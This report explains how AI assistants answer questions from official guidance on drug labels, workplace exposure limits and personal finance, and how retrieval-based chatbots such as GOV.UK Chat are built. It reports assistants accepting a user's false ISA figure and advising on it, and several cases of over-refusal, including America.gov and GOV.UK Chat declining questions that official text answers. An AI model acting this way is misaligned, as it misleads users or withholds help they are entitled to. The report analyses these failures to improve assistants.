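# AI assistants and official guidance: getting answers right on health, workplace safety and personal finance

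## Official guidance and how an assistant answers from it

Official guidance is text that a body with authority over a matter has issued or approved. Examples include a prescription drug's label, the legal limit on a gas in workplace air, and a tax authority's page about savings accounts. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to reply to what a person types. People ask them many questions that an official text already answers, such as how much of a medicine to take, how much carbon monoxide an employer may lawfully allow in a garage, or how long a taxpayer has to contest a bill. The person asking usually doesn't have the text to check the reply against, so a wrong figure or a missing exception can injure them or cost them money.

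### How many people ask

For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots, and 42% of those users, or 20% of all adults, used them to get medical advice. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, asked about the broader category of "health information" and got higher numbers. Its *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. In a later KFF poll (2026), from May, monthly use of AI for health information and advice was 29%, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and that such messages make up over 5% of the total. That count covers all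 of healthcare, so only an unknown share of it concerns questions that a label or guideline could settle.

Fewer people ask about money, and the share depends heavily on who is counted. In *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, Kemp reports for the polling firm Gallup that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used an AI tool. Three-quarters of adults had sought guidance, so this is 13 or 14% of all adults. In Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments*, a poll of 1,000 US adults in March 2026, 25% had used AI to manage money or investments, but the question included investing and set no time limit. Nine per cent had made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending based on what they learned.

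The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, commissioned a survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that 16% used AI for personal finance. Of those users, 72% had it summarise or explain information and 61% asked it what they should do. In September 2025, the consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults and found that 19% always or often relied on AI for medical advice, and 17% relied on it for financial advice.

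Chatbot use for workplace safety questions is harder to estimate. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but they did not count questions about hazards separately.

### Three kinds of official text

Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, describe the drug labels of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the legally authoritative documents on prescription drugs in the United States. These labels are long documents for prescribers, not the stickers on bottles. The 700 labels the researchers collected averaged about 7,700 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), or roughly 5,500 words, and some were several times that length.

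The label for Zorvolex, a brand of the painkiller diclofenac, shows the layout. It opens with the Highlights, a short summary with a standard notice that it does not include everything needed to use the drug safely. A boxed warning, the most prominent kind, covers heart attack, stroke and bleeding in the stomach or gut. The dosage section sets 35 mg three times a day for osteoarthritis pain, and 18 mg or 35 mg three times a day for acute pain. The contraindications are the circumstances in which a patient should not take the drug at all, such as heart bypass surgery or a past allergic reaction to aspirin. The interactions section lists medicines that can cause problems when taken with the drug, including the blood thinner warfarin. According to other parts of the label, food may make the capsules less effective, and patients cannot substitute other diclofenac products milligram for milligram.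 Answering an ordinary question such as "can I take this with dinner and my blood thinner?" therefore requires at least two parts of the label.

An exposure limit is much shorter. It consists of a substance, a value, an averaging time and a legal status. For carbon monoxide, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets 50 parts per million (ppm) as an average over eight hours. To compare a shift with the limit, one multiplies each concentration by the hours spent at it, adds the products and divides by eight. A mechanic who spends six hours at 40 ppm and two hours at 90 ppm has an average of

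(6 × 40 + 2 × 90) / 8 = 52.5 ppm,

which is over the limit, although the air was below 50 ppm for three-quarters of the day. Some substances have a ceiling instead, a concentration that nobody should exceed for any length of time; for chlorine it is 1 ppm. An assistant that gets the number right and the averaging time wrong has got the limit wrong.

OSHA's *Chemical Exposure Health Data* adds two cautions about interpreting a reading. First, inspectors may change a worker's sampler several times in a shift, so one sample may not be directly comparable with the limit. Second, OSHA's permissible exposure limits are legally enforceable but do not mark an absolute boundary between safe and unsafe air. Other bodies publish lower limits for carbon monoxide that have no legal force.

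Consumer-finance texts come as general rules and as notices to one person. One general rule is that a saver may pay up to £20,000 each tax year into individual savings accounts (ISAs), UK accounts that shelter savings and investments from tax. Such rules change on fixed dates. In November 2025 the UK government announced that from April 2027 savers under 65 may put no more than £12,000 of this allowance into cash. A notice of deficiency is a letter to one person in which the US Internal Revenue Service formally determines that they owe more tax. The recipient has 90 days from the date of mailing to petition the Tax Court, or 150 days if the letter is addressed to a person outside the United States. Working out the recipient's deadline therefore requires the date on the letter as well as the general rule.

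### Four routes to an answer

An assistant can answer closed-book, using only what the model learned in training. The training material stops at some date and may include several editions of a rule, several countries' versions of it and other people's paraphrases, which the model may mix up. Xiong and colleagues tested ten models on questions drawn from their 700 labels. Closed-book accuracy averaged 22% on questions whose answer was in a single section of the label. Newer models have since replaced the newest ones tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the 22% figure is dated. The difference between the same models' accuracy with and without the text is more likely to last.

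With live web search, the assistant turns the question into a search query, a search engine returns pages, and the model reads some of them and writes a reply, usually with links. Google's summaries above its search results work this way, and 60% of US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read such summaries. The query can omit a fact that the answer depends on, such as the asker's country. The search engine can rank a forum post, a commercial site or last year's page above the official one. The model can also misread or disregard a good page. Which? found, for example, that Copilot listed Which? as a source on a travel question but relied on other research instead.

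With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from a chosen collection of documents, such as every current drug label, instead of the open web. Software splits each document into passages. When a question arrives, a retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it, and the model writes its answer from the top few. The collection may lack the governing text or hold an old edition of it, the splitting may separate an exception from its rule, and the retriever may miss the relevant passage. For single-section questions, the best retriever that Xiong and colleagues tried, which gave equal weight to shared words and similarity of meaning, ranked 58% of the needed passages first and 81% in the top ten. For the remaining fifth, the model would have had to answer without the evidence.

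A RAG system can also go wrong after it has passed its tests. Its answers can change when the model's supplier releases a new version or the builder updates the collection, even if nobody has changed the rest of the product. Zhou (2026) treats this as a separate risk in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*.

The user can also upload the document. In the FCA's survey, 24% of people who used AI for personal finance had uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements. Uploading removes the search for a source, but the model must still find the relevant passage. When models received the whole label with the question, accuracy on single-section questions averaged 53%. When they received only the passage that held the answer, the ten models scored between 78% and 82%. Accuracy also fell as labels grew longer, with a rank correlation of −0.57 between length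 and score. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be finding the right passage. However, the researchers asked for citations only when they supplied the whole label, and that extra task may explain some of the drop. Users can also introduce errors by uploading an old letter or a photograph of only the first page.

### Kinds of error

The routes fail at different points, but the faults that reach the reader fall into a small number of types.

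| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | The answer gives a figure, date or unit that differs from the governing text | 100 ppm as the eight-hour US limit for carbon monoxide |
| Wrong version | The answer matches an edition that is not in force on the relevant date | A dose from a label that the manufacturer has since revised |
| Wrong jurisdiction | The answer matches the text of an authority with no power over the asker's case | The US limit of 50 ppm for a worker in Britain, where the limit is 20 ppm |
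| Omission | The answer leaves out a condition, exception or threshold that changes what the person should do | The Zorvolex dose, with nothing about warfarin, for someone who has mentioned taking it |
| Accepted false premise | The answer builds on a mistake in the question | Advice on investing a "£25k annual ISA allowance" |
| Unsupported addition | The answer contains a statement that the text does not support | "Below 50 ppm you need no ventilation", as though the limit included it |
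| Over-refusal | The assistant declines although the text settles the question | "Ask your pharmacist", when the label covers taking the capsules with food |

Which? put the ISA question to several assistants. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure, which could lead a saver to pay in more than the rules allow.

An answer can have several of these faults, and some cases are borderline. For example, a tax page for the wrong year usually gives the wrong value too. The useful label is then "wrong version", because that is the cause someone has to fix.

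Over-refusal differs from abstention, which is correctly declining to answer because the text does not settle the question. Given the full label, the models in Xiong and colleagues' test declined between 11% and 21% of the single-section questions that the label answered. Claude Opus had the lowest rate of needless refusal, but it also answered 23% of the questions that the label could not answer, while no other model exceeded 4%. Because lowering one of these rates tends to raise the other, builders should track both.

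### True, faithful and complete

People often mean one of three things when they call an answer "accurate". Suppose it is May 2027, the new cash limit is in force, and a 40-year-old woman asks how much she can put into a cash ISA this year. The assistant has a government page saved in 2026.

If it replies "£20,000", the answer is faithful, because the supplied text supports it, but false. If it ignores the page and replies "£12,000" from its training, the answer is true but unfaithful. She is better off, but anyone who checks the reply against its stated source will find a contradiction, and the next answer from memory may be wrong. If the assistant is instead given the current page and replies that the annual ISA allowance is £20,000, the answer is both true and faithful, but she may still put £8,000 too much into cash. The answer is incomplete because it leaves out a threshold that changes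 what she should do.

An answer is faithful if it matches the text supplied to the assistant, so a closed-book answer can't be faithful and can only be compared with the governing text afterwards. Completeness depends on who is asking. The 150-day period in a notice of deficiency sets the deadline for a taxpayer whose notice is addressed to Lisbon, but is irrelevant if the notice is addressed to Ohio. A longer answer isn't necessarily better, since pasting in the whole Zorvolex label would leave nothing out but would help hardly anyone.

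Zhou's risk list groups two of these faults together. It counts an output as a factual error if it contradicts an authoritative source or if it omits critical facts that a competent expert would consider necessary. This grouping is reasonable for a list of risks, because either fault can hurt the user, but it is too coarse for someone repairing an assistant. An answer that is faithful to its source but false needs a newer document. An unfaithful answer needs tighter control over what the model may add, and an incomplete one may need a wider search or a question to the user about age or country.

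### Why the asker seldom notices

A user who asks an assistant for an exposure limit can't tell from the answer alone whether it is wrong. An incorrect limit looks like a correct one, and the user asked because they didn't know the number. Users' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that answers are correct. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, and 56% of adults told KFF they were confident they could tell true from false in such information, but neither figure comes from comparing answers with the official guidance.

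Omissions are harder for the asker to notice than wrong values, because the reply contains no sentence to doubt. An accepted false premise may be even harder to notice, because the asker made the mistake and the reply agrees with it. When an assistant over-refuses, the asker can't tell whether the label doesn't cover the question or the assistant failed to find the passage.

Links and citations help only readers who open them, and even then not always. Xiong and colleagues found that models often cited plausible passages that were incomplete or weren't the ones the reference answer was based on. Some of those citations were probably sound, because drug labels repeat information. But a patient who follows a link to a 5,000-word document and finds the drug's name and a dose on the right page has little reason to read on to the contraindications.

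People also tend to discover their mistakes late. A saver who pays too much into an ISA may not find out until the tax authority writes months later. A taxpayer in Ohio who believes they have 150 days to petition the Tax Court, rather than 90, will probably discover the error only when the court dismisses the petition, after the deadline has passed.

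## Deciding which official text governs the question

The question "how long may someone work in noise of 95 decibels?" has more than one official answer, and two answers from the US government alone differ by a factor of five. Builders therefore need a way to choose the governing text before they consider how well the assistant reads it. People who write test questions need one too, because graders using a reference answer from the wrong text will mark correct replies as errors.

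### The steps in order

1. Identify the jurisdiction, usually the place where the person works, lives or owes tax.
2. Find the body with authority over the matter in that place.
3. Establish whether its text is binding, so that a breach can bring a penalty, or advisory.
4. Find the version in force on the relevant date.
5. Match the person's circumstances to the rule or exception that covers them.

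People often don't say which place their question is about. An assistant can ask, or answer for the most likely place and state the assumption. Knowing the country may not be enough. More than twenty US states run their own workplace safety programmes with OSHA's approval. California, for example, has its own text, the Department of Industrial Relations' *Noise Exposure Computation*. It uses the same formula for noise dose as the similar federal appendix, but California can amend it without waiting for the federal government, as long as it protects workers at least as well as the federal version.

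The body that writes a text may have no power to enforce it. Safe Work Australia's *Workplace exposure limits for airborne contaminants* (2025) is a national list, but it binds employers only where a state, territory or federal government has adopted the model laws behind it. Authority can also depend on the industry. OSHA's general noise standard covers American factories but not mines, which fall under the Mine Safety and Health Administration.

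Official documents with the same name can differ in legal force. Australia's older limits on airborne chemicals were called "workplace exposure standards" (WES), and employers had to keep exposure within them. New Zealand uses the same name and abbreviation for guideline values. In *WorkSafe releases practical guidance on workplace exposure standards* (2026), WorkSafe New Zealand describes them as "not compulsory limits" and tells businesses to begin by eliminating or minimising exposure as far as reasonably practicable. An assistant that confused the two countries' documents could tell an employer in Auckland that a guideline value is a legal limit, or tell one in Sydney that a legal limit is only guidance.

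The rules that apply are usually those in force when the event happened, which may be well before the question is asked. A taxpayer who amends a 2024 return in 2026 needs the 2024 rules. Old editions stay online for such cases, but they can also mislead. A search for the US noise rule may turn up OSHA's *Occupational noise exposure* (2002), an old edition of the regulation that is still on a government site under an official heading. Even a regulator's own page may be out of date, and California's carries a notice that the state does not guarantee the text is current or accurate.

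A person's circumstances determine which rule in an official text applies, and sometimes which text to use. For example, workplace noise limits don't apply to someone who lives next door to the factory. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page *Understanding Noise Exposure Limits*, the Environmental Protection Agency recommended in a 1974 report that the general public's exposure average no more than 70 dBA (decibels adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different pitches) over 24 hours. The report stated explicitly that this was not a regulation.

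### How long may someone work at 95 dBA?

Suppose the person asking works in an American factory, in a state without its own safety programme. OSHA then has authority, and its noise standard is binding. OSHA's *Noise Exposure Computation*, a mandatory appendix to the standard, gives the reference time T, in hours, for a sound level L:

T = 8 / 2^((L − 90) / 5).

At 90 dBA the exponent is zero and T is eight hours. Each further 5 dBA halves the time, and specialists call this 5-dB step the exchange rate. At 95 dBA,

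T = 8 / 2^((95 − 90) / 5) = 8 / 2 = 4 hours.

NIOSH, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, is the US government's research institute for workplace hazards. It recommends no more than 85 dBA over an eight-hour shift, with an exchange rate of 3 dB. Putting those two numbers in place of OSHA's gives

T = 8 / 2^((L − 85) / 3),

and at 95 dBA

T = 8 / 2^(10/3) = 8 / 10.08 = 0.79 hours, or about 48 minutes.

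A reader can check this without the formula. The recommended time is eight hours at 85 dBA, four at 88, two at 91 and one at 94, so at 95 dBA it must be a little under an hour.

Both figures are official because Congress gave the two agencies different jobs. OSHA makes and enforces rules, while NIOSH does research and recommends limits. OSHA took its 90 dBA limit and 5-dB exchange rate from an earlier rule for federal contractors. When NIOSH proposed 85 dBA in 1972, it acknowledged that it could not determine whether the limit was technically feasible. It also acknowledged that about 15% of people exposed at 85 dBA for a working lifetime would still lose hearing because of the noise.

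An increase of 3 dB doubles the sound energy, so a 3-dB exchange rate, which halves the permitted time at each step, keeps the total energy constant. With a 5-dB exchange rate, the permitted energy grows as the noise gets louder. A worker who spends the full four hours at 95 dBA receives about five times NIOSH's recommended maximum daily dose.

Four hours is the legal answer only if the rest of the shift is quiet. OSHA divides the time spent at each level, C, by the reference time for that level and adds the results to get a dose in per cent:

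D = 100 × (C1/T1 + C2/T2 + ...).

Four hours at 95 dBA followed by four at 90 dBA give a dose of 100 × (4/4 + 4/8) = 150%, which is over the 100% limit and corresponds to an eight-hour average of 92.9 dBA. At a dose of 50%, which a worker reaches after two hours at 95 dBA, the employer must run a hearing conservation programme with hearing tests and protectors. Above 100%, the employer must use feasible engineering or scheduling controls and, where these fall short, hearing protection that brings the exposure down, so working more than four hours at 95 dBA can be lawful.

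A good answer to the factory worker might read: "Federal law allows four hours a day at 95 dBA if the rest of your shift is quiet. You may work longer only if your employer has cut the noise as far as feasible and gives you adequate hearing protection. NIOSH, the government's research institute, recommends no more than about 48 minutes without protection. This recommendation isn't binding, but following it protects your hearing better. Once you spend two hours a day at this level, your employer must offer hearing tests and protectors."

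If a safety manager asks what OSHA allows, the assistant can leave out NIOSH. But it would be wrong to give NIOSH's 48 minutes as the legal limit, even if that is a prudent number.

Copies of these formulas can contain errors. In plain text, OSHA's formula can lose its exponent and become "T = 8 divided by 2 (L minus 90) divided by 5". Worked from left to right, this happens to give the correct four hours at 95 dBA, but it gives eight hours at 100 dBA, where OSHA's table allows two. The conversion table on OSHA's page also appears to contain a misprint, because it lists an average of 90.9 dB for a dose of 114% and 90.1 dB for 115%, while the formula on the same page gives 91.0 dB for the higher dose. AIHA's *Allowable Exposure Time*, from an American association of workplace-hygiene specialists, prints the NIOSH formula correctly but introduces it with OSHA's 90 dB and 5-dB exchange rate.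 Anyone writing reference answers from such pages should recalculate the numbers instead of copying them.

### OSHA, NIOSH and ACGIH limits compared

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) publishes a third American figure for many airborne chemicals. Despite its name, ACGIH is a private scientific association.

| | OSHA permissible exposure limit | NIOSH recommended exposure limit | ACGIH threshold limit value |
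|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on employers under OSHA's authority | Advisory | None, unless a law or contract adopts it |
| Usual averaging time | 8 hours | Up to 10 hours a day in a 40-hour week; 8 hours for noise | 8 hours a day in a 40-hour week |
| Age | Mostly 1971 | Varies; many date from the 1970s and 1980s | Varies; ACGIH publishes a new list each year |
| Carbon monoxide | 50 ppm | 35 ppm | 25 ppm |
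| Noise | 90 dBA, 5-dB exchange rate | 85 dBA, 3-dB exchange rate | 85 dBA, 3-dB exchange rate |

A garage worker's exposure to a steady 30 ppm of carbon monoxide over eight hours is within the OSHA and NIOSH limits but above ACGIH's, so an assistant shouldn't call the air "safe" just because it is legal.

NIOSH's 35 ppm limit is 30% lower than OSHA's 50 ppm, but the two have different averaging times. An average of 35 ppm over a ten-hour day amounts to 35 × 10 = 350 ppm-hours, only an eighth less than the 50 × 8 = 400 that OSHA allows over eight hours. An answer that gives the two limits without their averaging times exaggerates the difference for someone on a long shift.

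A document's age also matters, and an older document can show a stricter limit than the current one. OSHA took most of its chemical limits from values ACGIH published in 1968. In 1989 it tried to update hundreds of them at once and cut the carbon monoxide limit to 35 ppm, but a federal appeals court struck down the whole update in 1992 and the limit went back to 50 ppm. A federal document from 1990 therefore shows a limit of 35 ppm, which looks more modern than the 50 ppm now in force.

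ACGIH has no authority over any workplace, so its threshold limit values become official guidance only where someone with authority adopts them. British Columbia's workplace regulation adopts them for many substances. The same value can therefore be law in Vancouver but only expert advice in Seattle.

### Australia's change of limits

In Australia, the correct answer to a question about workplace exposure limits depends on the date. Safe Work Australia's *Changes to workplace exposure limits* (2025) records that ministers approved a revised list of limits and renamed the "standards" as "limits", both with effect from 1 December 2026. The new name was meant to make clear that employers must not exceed the values. Comcare's *Transition from Workplace Exposure Standards to Workplace Exposure Limits for airborne contaminants* (2026), a notice from the federal regulator dated 5 June, gives the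 same start date, with the old list applying until 30 November.

Most values stayed the same, but the limit for acetone, a common solvent, fell. The old list allowed an average of 500 ppm over eight hours, and Safe Work Australia gives 250 ppm in the new one. On that timetable, a workshop that averaged 300 ppm on both days complied on Monday 30 November but was in breach on Tuesday 1 December. An assistant that answered "500 ppm" on the Tuesday was wrong. The old figure still applies, though, if an inspector asks in December about a sample from mid-November.

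An assistant that always preferred the newest document would have made the opposite error. The new list is dated July 2025, so for more than a year the assistant would have told employers that a limit of 250 ppm already applied to them. A builder who wants to filter a collection for current pages needs each text's effective and expiry dates as well as its publication date.

A saved page can go out of date without showing it. In September 2026, Safe Work Australia's *WES and WEL resources* still told employers to follow the old list until 1 December. A copy of that sentence remains usable because it includes the end date, so a model given today's date can infer whether the instruction has lapsed. But a row copied from the old table, with "acetone" and "500", doesn't include an end date.

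The new list also removes some limits. For certain cancer-causing chemicals that can damage genes, the reviewers could not set an exposure level that would protect workers, so from 1 December these chemicals have no numerical limit. An assistant that replied only that there is no exposure limit would be accurate but dangerously incomplete, because employers must still eliminate these chemicals, replace them with something safer if possible, or reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

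The table alone also isn't enough for longer shifts. An employer with twelve-hour shifts may need to keep acetone below 250 ppm, and the agency advises employers to have a qualified professional calculate the adjustment. An assistant with only the table should explain this and not give an adjusted figure.

In Victoria, which workplace safety law applies depends on the employer as well as the location. The state has its own law, and OHS Reps' *Workplace Exposure Limit (WEL) Changes from December*, from a Victorian trade-union site for safety representatives, reports that the state had not yet confirmed whether it would adopt the new limits. But some large employers, including Australia Post, Telstra and the transport company Linfox, insure themselves under a federal scheme and come under federal safety law, so they would have to meet the new limits at their Victorian sites anyway. Unless Victoria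 adopts the new limits, two warehouses on the same Melbourne street can have different legal limits for the same solvent, and an assistant that asks only which state the user is in would not be able to tell which limit applies.

### When experts dispute the official source

The official text settles the legal question in all these cases once someone has found it. But many doctors no longer trust the official text on childhood vaccines in the United States. The CDC's website used to say that studies show "no link" between childhood vaccines and autism. *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025), an article on the left-leaning news site National Memo, reports that the agency rewrote that language in November 2025, which dismayed its own scientists.

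In August 2026 President Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had yet to produce evidence of such a link. The same month, Yandell, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* that several of Kennedy's statements about health, including autism and vaccination, were false, misleading or baseless. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source, and that some have started writing their own guidance.

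The US government launched an AI assistant, America.gov, on 29 September 2026 and promised that it would answer only from official government sources. The next day, Gounder (2026), a physician and CBS News correspondent, published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. She asked the assistant 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported both right and wrong answers. She points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

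The builder can fix an answer that misreports the CDC's page, but one that accurately reports a mistaken page will stay wrong until the agency corrects the page or the builder changes sources. To tell these faults apart, a tester needs two reference answers for each disputed question, one from the official text and one from the evidence. Because the test included contested subjects, its error rate would be a poor estimate of the rate on routine questions, such as the dose on a drug label.

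An assistant confined to official sources can still contradict officials. Trump had claimed that the country required "72 jabs" for children. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, found that the America.gov chatbot rejected the figure. It explained that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians and that, with combination vaccines, children need fewer injections than the number of diseases covered. The reply corrected a false premise and kept advice separate from legal requirements.

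The chatbot was inconsistent about which questions it would answer. Legum reports that on launch day it answered a question about grocery prices from official statistics in the morning, refused in the afternoon and was answering such questions again by the evening. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election on 29 September and declined the same question a day later. It was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. Nothing suggests that the official records had changed between answers, so these look like over-refusals. Testers should record the time of each answer and repeat the question later.

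Still, there are good reasons to answer strictly from official sources. Anyone can check such an answer against a named page. A builder who allows other sources has to decide which experts count, and few people who build a benefits or tax assistant are qualified to judge disputes in epidemiology. A policy of reporting disagreement is also easy to abuse, because a few dissenters can make a settled matter look open. And often the user just needs the rule. An employer who expects an inspection needs to know that OSHA's carbon monoxide limit is 50 ppm, even if toxicologists disagree with that limit.

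The argument for reporting scientific disagreement depends on whether the official text sets a rule or makes a factual claim. OSHA can make 50 ppm the legal limit by issuing a rule, but editing a CDC web page doesn't change whether vaccines cause autism. When an agency makes a factual claim, its authority is useful mainly as a sign that competent people have reviewed the evidence. That sign is much less reliable if doctors have reason to think that someone skipped or overrode the review. An assistant limited to the agency's page would then pass on any mistake with a government citation, giving the user even less reason to doubt it.

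This argument seems the stronger one for factual claims about health, but the official text should govern questions about legal rules. A single question can involve both. A parent who asks whether a child "needs" the measles vaccine may want to know whether the school requires it, which depends on state law, or whether the CDC recommends it, which the CDC's current schedule shows. If the parent is asking whether the vaccine is safe, the answer depends on the studies. In that case, an assistant can give the CDC's current wording with its date, mention that the agency changed its position in November 2025, and explain that studies have found no link with autism.

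The builder should decide in advance which other bodies the assistant may cite, such as the American Academy of Pediatrics or foreign health agencies, and on which subjects, so that the choice doesn't depend on how a user phrases the question. However, a government that runs its own assistant has little incentive to include its critics.

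## Building an assistant that answers only from official text

Once a builder has chosen the governing texts, the assistant has to find the right passage for each question and keep its reply to what that passage supports. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the British government's phone app, does this with guidance from the GOV.UK website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built the first prototype in July 2023. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS lists the six criteria it uses to judge the system:

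- Groundedness: the answer keeps strictly to the GOV.UK passages that the search returned.
- Relevance and answer rate: the answer addresses the question, and the system deals correctly with questions outside its scope.
- Factual accuracy: every fact agrees with GOV.UK.
- Factual completeness: the answer includes all necessary details.
- Reliability: performance and answers stay consistent.
- Reputational safety: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

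A grounded answer is faithful to its source, but it can still be factually wrong if the page is out of date. GDS wanted each change to improve at least one criterion without harming the others. This is stricter than requiring a higher average score, because telling the assistant to answer more often can raise the answer rate while lowering accuracy.

### Selecting and filtering the collection

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and some contain personal data. According to the government's technical record, GDS's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), software removes whole types of document that are likely to contain such data or that don't suit a chatbot, leaving about 100,000 pages. Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, gives a later figure of 80,000 pages of guidance.

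The filter relies on metadata, which means labels such as a page's type and date. Nobody could approve 700,000 pages by hand, but an assistant that answers questions about exposure limits may need only a few dozen documents, and a specialist can read each one before it is added.

A wide collection of official documents lets the assistant answer more questions, but it may then draw on old editions and news releases instead of the current rule. A narrow collection reduces that risk but lacks detail. GOV.UK Chat uses general guidance and leaves out the manuals of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot*. General pages suit most taxpayers better than technical manuals, but they may not cover an unusual case.

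If the collection is missing a published text, the assistant will refuse or reply vaguely to questions that the text answers. Testers can find these gaps by searching by hand for answers to the questions the assistant didn't answer. A page that has been replaced by a newer version is harder to notice, because the assistant's answer will match its source.

GOV.UK's publishing software sends each page to the chatbot's search index whenever someone publishes or updates it. This keeps the wording current, but the builder still has to record when each rule takes effect. Errors on the site also reach the index. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), GDS warned departments that the chatbot could only be as good as the content they publish.

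### Splitting pages into passages

The 2023 prototype worked with whole pages. GDS reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that the prototype sometimes couldn't answer a question because the page was too long for the model. Cutting pages into pieces of equal length solves that problem but can split a list of conditions.

GDS now splits pages at their headings and keeps the headings with the text. The model receives each passage with those headings and a description of its page. For example, the headings "Self Assessment" and "If you have become a landlord" show who must register, and for what, when a passage reads only "You must register by 5 October." The headings also give the search more words to match. The 100,000 pages produce roughly 700,000 passages.

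Short passages match a question more precisely, while long ones are more likely to keep a rule and its exception together. A builder can get some of both benefits by searching short passages and then giving the model the whole section around the best match. Table rows need to keep their column headings, because a row with "acetone" and "250" is of little use without the unit and averaging time that the headings give.

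When official text is split badly into passages, the typical result is an answer that states the rule correctly but leaves out an exception under the next heading. If a tester finds the missing exception in a neighbouring passage, changing the model probably won't help.

### Routing the question and asking for missing facts

GOV.UK Chat first checks each question for patterns such as an email address or a 16-digit card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. A language model then classifies the question as, for instance, a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK can answer, and chooses a response from a fixed set. A builder could use written rules for this instead, which would be easier to inspect and whose mistakes would be easier to anticipate, but a model better handles the many ways people phrase the same request.

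A writer for Which? ran into this in May 2026, when she asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, it said the response didn't meet its content guidelines. The wording suggests that the router stopped the early attempts and a later check stopped the third. GDS deliberately excludes advice, so refusing to plan someone's estate is defensible. But GOV.UK publishes the rules on exemptions and gifts, and the chatbot could have stayed within its scope by setting them out without recommending anything. Its failure to do so looks like over-refusal.

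Other questions are within scope but leave out a fact the chatbot needs. In the first public pilot, the chatbot couldn't confidently answer some questions because of how people phrased them, and some of those people got no answer. GDS then let the chatbot ask clarifying questions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions, but doesn't say how much of this is due to the change.

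*'Active listening' for chat interfaces* (Kowalczyk) describes a review of 200 real question-and-answer pairs from a system connected to all GOV.UK content. The government team found at least eight ways to improve the conversations, including asking before answering, double-checking when unsure and getting to the point. When someone asked "What is the State Pension age?", the system replied that it had no specific information and linked to an online checker. The team sketched a better reply that first gave the current age, 66, then explained that it was rising to 67 and offered help with planning for retirement. Starting with a clarifying question would have been a poor choice here, because most people who ask want the general figure.

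Kowalczyk also discusses the burden of extra steps on the user. A workable rule is to ask only when the missing fact would change the answer. If there are only two possible answers, the assistant can often save the user a turn by giving both with their conditions: "You have 90 days, or 150 if the notice is addressed to you outside the United States."

Earlier messages can supply missing facts, but they can also lead to wrong answers. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official help page, recommends clearing the conversation before asking about something new, because this makes the answers more accurate. If a user asks about a parent's pension and then about their own, the assistant may use the parent's age for both. Testers should therefore include conversations that change subject, as well as single questions.

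### Searching by words and by meaning

A word search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It works well for names and codes, such as the number of a tax form, but badly when the public and the government use different words for the same thing.

For a search by meaning, an embedding model turns each passage, and then the question, into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between a question q and a passage p is the cosine,

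similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|),

where the top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the lists' lengths as geometric vectors. With lists of only two numbers, a question (3, 1) and a passage (2, 1) score 7 / (√10 × √5) = 0.99, while the same question and a passage (1, 3) score 6 / (√10 × √10) = 0.60. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

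GOV.UK Chat searches by meaning, using Amazon's Titan embedding model. This helped when *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), a test by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), included a question about a "heating payment". The chatbot correctly took this to mean the winter fuel payment. But searching by meaning can miss distinctions that matter in official text. Two drug labels, or pages for two tax years, may have nearly identical embeddings even though only one answers the question.

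Many builders therefore run both searches and merge the rankings, as Xiong and colleagues' best retriever for drug labels did. One common method gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points from each search. A passage that ranks first by words and ninth by meaning gets 1/61 + 1/69 = 0.0309, while one that ranks third in both gets 2/63 = 0.0317. The second passage scores slightly higher because it ranks fairly high in both searches. GDS has experimented with this kind of hybrid search but describes its current system as semantic. The case for including a word search seems strong for drug names, chemicals and form numbers.

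### Re-ranking the results

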